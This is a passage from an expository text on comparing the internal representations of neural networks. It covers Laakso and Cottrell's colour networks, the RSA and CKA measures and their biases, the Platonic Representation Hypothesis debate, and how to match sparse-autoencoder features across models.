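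### Networks that name colours

Laakso and Cottrell replied that there is no need to match the axes. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same *m* stimuli and record the hidden activation for each.
2. Within each network, calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of activations, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
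3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The lists have the same length however many neurons each network has. To try the method out, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They described each sample in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

| Input code | Numbers per sample | What the numbers are |
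|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | light intensity at 12 wavelengths, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 intensities, each as an 8-digit binary number |
| Gaussian | 60 | the same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential code is less arbitrary than it looks, because the list was sorted by colour.

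In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden neurons on each code, starting each network from different random weights. The correlations between networks trained on the same code were all above 0.87. They were all above 0.8 between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between these networks and those trained on the sequential code.

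The second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten and used only the real code (now with 61 intensities) and a sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among the larger networks, those of different sizes trained on the same code had an average correlation of 0.93. Their hidden geometry did not simply reproduce that of the inputs, since hidden distances correlated with input distances at an average of only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential code.

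This answers the worry about different numbers of neurons, at least for small networks with a simple task. The evidence about different "species" is weaker, because the real, binary and Gaussian codes represent the same intensities, and the distances between inputs in these codes already had correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1. The sequential code was almost uncorrelated with the others, so it provides the proper test. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on the real and sequential codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was probably the cause. Even so, the result shows that two networks can learn to apply the same five colour names and still arrange the colours quite differently.

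### What similar distances leave open

Churchland welcomed this work as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he had confused semantic space, whose axes stand for properties such as redness, with neural space, whose axes are neurons. Laakso and Cottrell address how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore liken this to asking how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, and they see no reason to assume that brain states similar in this sense have similar contents.

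Suppose a network places red, yellow, green and blue at the corners of a square, in that order. If we lose track of which colour produced which point, we can't recover it from the distances, because a square can be rotated or flipped onto itself in eight ways. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this ambiguity by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it, so the stimuli, not the distances, determine which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other.

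Churchland could accept this, since by then he held that causal relations with the world help to give points their content. Fodor and Lepore ask why, in that case, positions are needed at all. If a representation of redness gets its content from its causal links with red things, a representation of dogs could get its content from its links with dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says that the perceived failings of similarity theories helped prompt the current interest in causal theories. Fodor and Lepore's objection is serious for geometry as a theory of what concepts are *about*. It matters less if we want only a criterion for the part of a concept that exact duplicates share, because no comparison of activations could settle broad content anyway.

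Even when the points are labelled, similar geometry may not mean that two networks share a concept. If every bird in a test set appears against the sky and every lorry on a road, a network that detects birds and lorries could have the same distances between points as one that detects sky and tarmac. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry may explain why studies comparing image networks with primate visual systems have reached contradictory conclusions.

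Distances also leave out how a network uses its activations. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons in which a certain pattern causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might have a different function or none. Comparing distances therefore covers only part of what Stich calls fat syntax. It includes the links from stimuli to internal states but omits those states' links with behaviour and with later internal states.

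Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity could not replace identity even if we could measure it. A landscape with a tiger may be very similar to one without, but an animal's survival depends on responding to the difference. Things that are similar are always similar in some respect, and it matters which. Likewise, a similarity score averaged over thousands of pairs of inputs can be high even if two networks differ on the few inputs a researcher cares about.

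### Two measures in current use

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers now use a close relative of Laakso and Cottrell's method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008. For each network, the researcher fills in a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. Each entry is the dissimilarity between two activations, such as the distance

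D_X(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where xᵢ is the first network's activation for stimulus i. The RSA score is the correlation between the entries of D_X and those of the second network's table, D_Y, with each pair of stimuli counted once. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the entries instead of their values. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, describe the table as a summary that "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons".

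Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed as an alternative to ignoring all invertible linear transformations. It compares similarities instead of distances. In its usual, linear form, the calculation is:

1. Subtract from each neuron's activations their average over all the stimuli. This is the centring.
2. For each pair of stimuli, multiply the two activations neuron by neuron and add up the results. This gives a table K for the first network, with entries Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, and a table L for the second.
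3. Calculate CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), where each sum covers every entry in the table.

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if no weighted sum of one network's neurons is correlated with any weighted sum of the other's. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an equivalent formula based on a statistical test of independence.

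The measures ignore different transformations:

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Changes that can alter the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with straight-line distances | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | stretching one neuron |
| RSA with 1 minus the correlation across neurons | rescaling any one activation, or adding the same number to all its entries | most rotations, stretching one neuron |
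| Linear CKA | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | stretching one neuron |

"RSA" is therefore a family of criteria, and a report of an RSA score should say which dissimilarity it uses.

### A case by hand

Suppose one network has two hidden neurons and another has one, and each receives pictures of a sparrow, a bat and a lorry.

| Stimulus | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
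| Sparrow | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Bat | (9, 0) | 3 |
| Lorry | (9, 12) | 9 |

RSA uses the three pairwise distances in each network. Sparrow and bat are 9 apart in the first network and 3 apart in the second, bat and lorry are 12 and 6 apart, and sparrow and lorry are 15 and 9 apart. Each distance is 6 greater in the first network than in the second, so the correlation is exactly 1.

For CKA, we first subtract the averages. The first network's activations become (−6, −4), (3, −4) and (3, 8), and the second's become −4, −1 and 5. The products are:

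| Pair | K | L | K × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, sparrow | 52 | 16 | 832 |
| Bat, bat | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Lorry, lorry | 73 | 25 | 1,825 |
| Sparrow, bat | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| Bat, lorry | −23 | −5 | 115 |
| Sparrow, lorry | −50 | −20 | 1,000 |

Each of the last three pairs occurs twice in the full table, so the top of the fraction is 832 + 25 + 1,825 + 2 × (−8 + 115 + 1,000) = 4,896. The squares add up to 14,724 for K and 1,764 for L, so the bottom is √(14,724 × 1,764), or about 5,096. CKA is therefore about 0.96.

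RSA gives these networks a perfect score even though the three points form a right-angled triangle in one and a straight line in the other. The score is a correlation, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every distance. Brown and Farivar argue more generally in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing pairs of dissimilarities cannot capture the shape of a representational space.

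### Large directions, outliers and small samples

Both measures give the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose each network has two neurons that vary independently. The first neuron is identical in the two networks, and the second neurons are unrelated. If the first neuron's activations are spread *a* times as widely as the second's, CKA equals *a*⁴/(*a*⁴ + 1). The score is 0.5 if the spreads are equal, 0.99 if the shared neuron's spread is three times as large as the other's, and 0.01 if it is a third as large. In all three cases, the networks share one of their two neurons. A concept that depends on a direction with little variation could therefore be present in one network and missing from the other while CKA stays close to 1.

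A single unusual input can have a similar effect. Suppose two one-neuron networks respond to four inputs with (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). These responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If both networks respond to a fifth input with 10, CKA rises to 0.91 and the correlation between distances rises from −0.5 to 0.94. Murphy and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues, who exploited this kind of weakness to change CKA almost at will. They moved a subset of the activations without changing what the network did.

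The number of inputs matters too. If two networks' activations are random and unrelated, CKA ought to be near 0. But according to an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote, for two layers of P neurons and N inputs it is about

P / (P + N + 1).

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. The inflation comes from the diagonal of each table, where every input is compared with itself. A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes this inflation.

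Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on real data by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high, but it hardly fell when they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for brain scans (fMRI) and about zero for magnetic recordings (MEG). Most of the agreement that ordinary CKA measured therefore didn't depend on which picture a person was looking at.

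### Do capable models converge?

These weaknesses became important in the debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one model learns from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that were true, different networks would come to share concepts without anyone designing them to.

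Part of the evidence came from comparing a vision model's activations on images with a language model's activations on their captions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated this test with 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. They identified two reasons why larger models might score higher even if their representations were no more alike. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the chance level of measures such as CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model is more likely to get a high score by luck.

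To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and, after each shuffle, took the best score among all pairs of layers. Let *c* be the level that only 5% of these scores exceed. A raw score *s* then becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or 0 if *s* is below *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

They also used a measure that depends only on neighbours. For each input, it finds the *k* inputs with the nearest activations in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share. The score is the average of these fractions. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, a single comparison of unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average, whatever the width of their layers.

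| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the misfit left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near which, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation that remains at 0.45, but the contrast with shared neighbours is clear. The correlations measure only how consistently similarity rises with ability, and a similarity score can rise steadily and still be low.

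*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local property and don't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that also doesn't use exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that the two trees share.

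On the same 204 combinations of models, this score also rose with model size after correction, and its rank correlation with the score for shared neighbours was 0.97. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less credit the more its lengths differed between the two networks. With a moderately strict penalty, under which a 10% difference in length reduces a link's credit to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the penalty can only lower the scores. The change in the trend is more informative: as the penalty became stricter, the scores rose less and less with model size at both scales.

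You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The evidence for the first half is good, but the evidence that convergence is global is less convincing, because a minimum spanning tree is largely made of local links. The link from any input to its nearest neighbour belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. This may be why the two scores agree so closely. They note themselves that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

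As of late 2026, there is solid evidence that vision and language models increasingly agree about which things are alike as they become more capable, but much weaker evidence that they agree about *how* alike those things are. Churchland's theory and Laakso and Cottrell's criterion both rely on distances, so the surviving form of the hypothesis supports them only partly. A theory that identified a concept by its neighbours would have stronger support, but it would draw coarser distinctions, because two networks can give every input the same ten nearest neighbours and still arrange the resulting groups differently.

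### Two meanings of "representational similarity"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Braun and colleagues found that function and representation can vary independently. Their networks kept giving the same answers while the hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. The two papers use these terms for different things, so their results don't conflict.

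Almudévar and Ortega define both kinds of similarity by information. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' activations, and let Y be the answer to some task. The networks are functionally similar for that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ gives about Y to someone who already knows Z₁. The equation therefore requires that neither network's activations give any information about the answer beyond what the other's give. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y.

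The proof that one implies the other uses a hierarchy of tasks. Suppose two networks are functionally similar for naming the species of an animal. Whether the animal is a bird follows from its species, so if neither network adds information about the species to what the other provides, neither can add information about whether it is a bird. Similarity on a detailed task therefore guarantees similarity on any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, so networks that are similar on it are similar on every task whose answer the input determines. The reverse does not hold, because two networks that are equally informative about birds may discard different details of the background.

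| | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Same representation | the same pattern of similarities among activations | the same information about the input |
| Same function | the same outputs | the same information about the task |

Multiplying one neuron's activation by ten changes the pattern of similarities but loses no information, because dividing by ten recovers the original. The rescaled network therefore differs from the original under Braun and colleagues' definition but not under Almudévar and Ortega's. The functional definitions also differ. If one network answers "bird" exactly when another answers "not a bird", their outputs always disagree but carry the same information.

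The information-based definition of representational similarity is also very easy to satisfy. If two networks each give every photograph in a collection a distinct activation, either activation is enough to identify the photograph, so neither adds information to the other. A trained network and one with random weights could both meet this condition. The theorem still holds for them, but only because it assumes a reader who can extract any information present, however difficult that is.

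Almudévar and Ortega therefore go on to limit the reader. They use a quantity called usable information, which measures how much an activation improves the predictions of a specified family of readers:

I_𝒱(Z → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | Z).

The first term is the lowest average prediction error that any reader in the family 𝒱 can achieve without the activation as input, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with it. Two representations may therefore be the same for one family and different for another. For example, a reader that can apply any linear map can undo the stretching of a neuron's activation, but a reader that can only rotate the axes can't. Almudévar and Ortega report that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance estimate usable information for particular families of readers.

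Choosing which transformations to ignore then means choosing how much computation the reader may do. That computation needs a limit, because a powerful enough reader could find the concept of a bird in the pixels of the photograph, before any network has processed them.

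## Matching individual features between networks

A similarity score for a whole layer can stay close to 1 even if one network has a concept that the other lacks. To find out which concepts two networks share, researchers compare one feature at a time, so they first need a list of each network's features. A layer's neurons make a poor list, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually make a better list with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

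### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE has two steps, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder takes a layer's activation h and produces a longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ makes most of these numbers zero and none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ of the original activation. In the simplest design, training minimises

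‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z (the TopK design).

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for birds, (0, 1) for lorries and (0.6, 0.8) for snow. The SAE could represent the activation (3, 4) as 3 × birds + 4 × lorries or as 5 × snow. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the second.

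Real dictionaries are far larger than the layers they describe. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on activations of 3,072 numbers. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training makes no use of meaning, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually from the texts or images that activate it most.

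### Four kinds of evidence that two features match

The most direct evidence that two features match is that they activate on the same inputs. A researcher runs the same texts or images through both networks and calculates the correlation between the two features' activations. This works for layers of any width. Like any comparison over a test set, however, it can't distinguish properties that always occur together in the inputs, such as birds and sky.

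Researchers can also compare features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, but this makes sense only within one activation space. The cosine is undefined between layers of different widths. Even when the widths are equal, it means nothing by itself, because the axes of separately trained networks do not correspond.

A third approach is to compare descriptions of features. A language model can read the passages that activate a feature and write a short explanation, such as "adverbs of frequency". Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use vectors instead of written explanations. They take the image patches that most activate a neuron, run them through a separate model that places images and text in a common space, and average the resulting vectors. Neurons from two different networks can then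 be compared by cosine similarity, though this measures how similar the patches are in the third model's representation.

Finally, two features may have the same downstream effects. If so, removing or amplifying each one should change the later layers or the outputs of the two networks in corresponding ways.

All four kinds of evidence require access to a network's activations, so none is behavioural in the sense of comparing only the network's outputs. But we can treat a feature as a small system and ask whether each kind of evidence concerns how the feature behaves or what it is made of.

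| Evidence | What the researcher compares | Behavioural or internal | Usable between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | activations over shared texts or images | behavioural | yes |
| Same direction | encoder or decoder vectors | internal | no, unless something aligns the spaces |
| Same description | the inputs that activate each feature most, as another model interprets them | behavioural | yes |
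| Same effect | changes after an intervention | behavioural at the outputs, internal in later layers | yes |

In Stich's terms, the inputs that activate a feature are its links with stimuli, and its downstream effects are its links with behaviour and other internal states. Two features would have to match in both to have the same fat syntax. A direction is closer to what Devitt calls form, a thing's physical shape as opposed to its role. Form is a good guide to role within one network, because the later layers respond in the same way to the same direction, but it is no guide between networks.

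Descriptions are the weakest evidence that two features match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and had learned nothing. Explanations of the resulting features could still score well on the standard test, which checks whether an explanation predicts which passages activate the feature. The most strongly activating inputs can also mislead. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, warn that two visual features may share their top images but be uncorrelated on all the others.

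### One-to-one matching by hand

With thousands of features on each side, researchers need a rule for choosing the pairs. One option is to give each feature its most similar counterpart, but then several features in one dictionary may have the same partner in the other. To avoid this, many studies look for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds it efficiently. Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these similarities:

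| | Feathers | Birdsong | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Legal citations | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The algorithm works with costs, so we first subtract each similarity from 1. We then subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and after that the smallest remaining cost in each column from the whole column. Neither step changes which matching is best, because every complete matching uses each row and each column exactly once. The result is:

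| | Feathers | Birdsong | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wings | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Legal citations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros can't be beaten. Wings must go with feathers and legal citations with punctuation, which leaves birds with birdsong. The total similarity is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8. (In larger tables, the zeros may not allow a complete matching at this stage, and the algorithm then adjusts the costs further.)

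This example shows two problems. The matching leaves out the most similar pair, birds and feathers at 0.9, because including it would leave wings paired with birdsong and lower the total to 1.4. Legal citations are paired with punctuation only because nothing else was left, and the algorithm has to give every feature a partner, even a feature with no real counterpart.

Most studies therefore keep only pairs above a threshold, often 0.7. In the example, this removes the match between legal citations and punctuation. Matching above a threshold is also not transitive, because two features can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and be at right angles to each other.

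### Matches between language models

The question of whether separately trained networks converge on the same features is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared individual neurons and groups of neurons across networks. It distinguished two ways networks could converge. Their individual features might be similar, or groups of features might span similar low-dimensional spaces even if no single feature had a counterpart. Much of the later evidence concerns this distinction.

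Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a hypothesis of the second type. They proposed that SAEs for different language models may find different features, but that the features are arranged in similar ways, up to a rotation. Their procedure combines evidence from inputs with evidence from geometry:

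1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations are most highly correlated with its own.
2. Discard pairs whose top five tokens are mostly punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common. Discard cases in which several features have the same partner.
3. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining features. One measure is RSA, applied to the distances between features instead of between inputs. The other, SVCCA, finds the mixtures of directions in the two spaces that are most highly correlated.
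4. Shuffle the pairs many times to see what scores arise by chance.

Laakso and Cottrell did not have to work out which points matched between networks, because they labelled each point with a stimulus. Features have no such labels, so they have to be paired using the correlations.

Lan and colleagues found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and also within groups of related features, such as those for emotions. Shuffling the same features lowers the scores, which is good evidence that features with similar triggers also have similar neighbours. But this evidence covers only the features that remain after the second step. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, though a feature for commas may be as real as one for anger. The models in each main comparison were also closely related, such as two sizes of Pythia or two versions of Llama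 3, partly because the method needs models that divide text into the same tokens.

Peng and colleagues compared less closely related models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so differences in tokens don't matter. Each model's dictionary had 131,072 features, of which about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The matches include very specific features, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, which could hardly have matched by chance. However, most features had no match at either threshold.

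### Matches between vision models, and whether they matter

One-to-one matching will miss a concept that one network represents with a single feature and another with a mixture of several. Kondapaneni and colleagues use a method that allows for such mixtures. For each class of object, they cut images into patches and record a network's activations. They then break the activations down into ten concepts and measure how much of each concept a patch contains. Next, they fit a linear regression to predict those amounts from the other network's activations, with a penalty that limits how many neurons it uses. The concept's similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts.

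To check that the method can find a known difference, the researchers trained two image classifiers to identify bird species. For one network, they pasted a small pink square onto 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a species of duck. For the other, they pasted it onto half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help identify any of them. Both networks identified about 34% of test images correctly. The first network had a concept that responded to the pink square. Its similarity score was about 0, meaning that the second network's activations barely helped predict it. Two other concepts of the first network had high scores. The method therefore found a large difference in one concept that the networks' accuracy did not reveal.

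In four comparisons between standard vision models, most concepts had scores above 0.6. To find out whether the differences mattered, Kondapaneni and colleagues first estimated how much each concept contributed to a network's decisions. In three of the four comparisons, several concepts with low or medium similarity were at least moderately important. They then carried out a replacement test:

1. Rebuild the first network's activation from its own concepts, but replace the amounts of one concept with the amounts predicted from the second network.
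2. Feed the rebuilt activation to the first network's classifier.
3. Compare the result with a baseline in which the replacement amounts come from a regression on the first network's own activations.

The rebuilt activation differed more from the baseline when the concept was less similar, but the classifier's probabilities and answers changed noticeably only if the concept was also important.

One important difference between a convolutional network and a vision transformer was in the class "barbell". The convolutional network had a concept for hands lifting barbells that the transformer's activations predicted poorly. The prediction responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. By this measure, the two networks recognise barbells partly through different concepts.

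The replacement test provides stronger evidence than correlation alone, but it shows only whether the second network contains enough information to replace a concept that the first network uses. The second network may not use that information itself. Reversing the roles tests the second network's own concepts, which may differ from the first's. To establish that both networks use a concept in the same way, a researcher would have to intervene on both.

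### Two dictionaries for one network

Two SAEs trained on the *same* network may not find the same features, which is a problem for all comparisons between SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Their features lie in the same activation space, so the cosines between them are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

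Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one still appeared in none of the other eight.

Forced pairing gives a partner even to features that have no close match. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The algorithm paired it with a feature for characters inside longer, often non-English, words, with an alignment of only 0.10. The citation feature had a good explanation, so the second SAE had missed an interpretable feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but that we should not treat them as a complete list of the features the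 model "truly" uses.

Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the SAE rather than from the network. Features reappear across runs much more often in SAEs with the simple penalty on z than in TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the features in one SAE with the penalty reappeared in nearly every run, against 52% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. But the TopK SAE captured more of the variation in the activations, 89% against 83%.

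### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the disagreement in more detail by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this fraction was 95% or more, and unstable if it was 5% or less. Most features had a fraction near 0% or 100%, and the average fraction was about 75%. Longer training reduced the number of unstable features, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

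Unstable features activated less than half as often as stable ones, and their explanations tended to be about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation rather than phrases or topics. When the researchers removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2, removing stable features damaged its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

However, the unstable features as a group occupied fewer dimensions of activation space than the stable features did, and those dimensions were much the same from one SAE to the next, so the unstable features were not random noise. The SAEs differed in how they divided this space into individual features.

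For example, suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions in each set are perpendicular and have length 1, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between directions from different sets is 2/3, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries can describe many of the same activations exactly, such as (1, 1, 1), which is the sum of the three directions in either one. If the three features usually occur together in similar amounts, neither dictionary is sparser than the other, and which one the SAE learns may depend on its random starting weights.

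Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this mechanism is enough to make features unstable, using artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every starting point, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this origin, but features for the months are natural candidates. According to Lan and colleagues, other researchers have found these features arranged in a circle in several language models, and a circle lies in a plane.

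### Good reconstructions before reproducible features

An SAE's features can also keep changing after the SAE already performs well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations with an SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for one TopK-style design on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

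| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner | Partner also has both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Meanwhile, the functional scores were already close. One of them, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It is 1 if the model predicts as well as before, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. For an SAE with 16,384 features, about 80 of them active at a time, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. The same gap between behaviour and internal structure occurs on a larger scale between whole networks.

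The strict figures depend heavily on the threshold. For the same design on another language model, Qwen3-8B, the share of matched features after 50 million tokens was 18% at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. Some of the matches counted at lower thresholds are poor. In one example with an average alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, both matchings paired a feature for cancer and other medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

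Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings may therefore be weak evidence that matched features share a meaning. It may partly result from the SAEs' starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs began from the same random weights. If they did, different starting weights would probably lower the agreement further.

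Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples end up with the same features as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary. It also makes the disputed assumption that there is only one such dictionary, ignoring the order of its features.

### The case for a unique dictionary

Peng and colleagues derive uniqueness from more basic assumptions. They suppose that every activation f(x) is exactly a sum of features from some "atomic" dictionary A, so that f(x) = Az(x), where at most K of the entries of z(x) are above zero for any input x. Two further conditions do most of the work:

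- No combination of up to 2K features comes close to cancelling out. If two lists of K features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K features that cancels completely, so each activation has only one description.
- The inputs are rich. Every set of K features occurs together, in amounts varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces could contain them all.

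Under these conditions, any dictionary that describes every activation exactly is either A with its features reordered or less economical than A. A different dictionary of the same size needs longer descriptions, and a smaller one must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

In the paper's example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree without a sidewalk, that person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the combined word saves nothing once trees and sidewalks occur separately.

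A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m with close to the lowest possible error recovers every atom for which pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), for some constant C. The theorem requires a suitable level of sparsity and mix of inputs. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

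Peng and colleagues tested this on the Gemini and Nemotron models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, up to size 131,072, at a cosine of 0.7. They also trained dictionaries of equal size on different collections of text. These dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair of collections. Principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, produced at most 15% shared features, and typically about 1%.

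These figures conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42% than they seem to. A small dictionary contains mostly common features, and a larger one has room to keep them. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size, including their many rare features, and required the encoder directions to match too. They also found that smaller dictionaries agree more and that the most frequent features tend to be shared. These results are consistent with nearly every SAE finding the same common features, while chance determines which of the many rare ones it finds.

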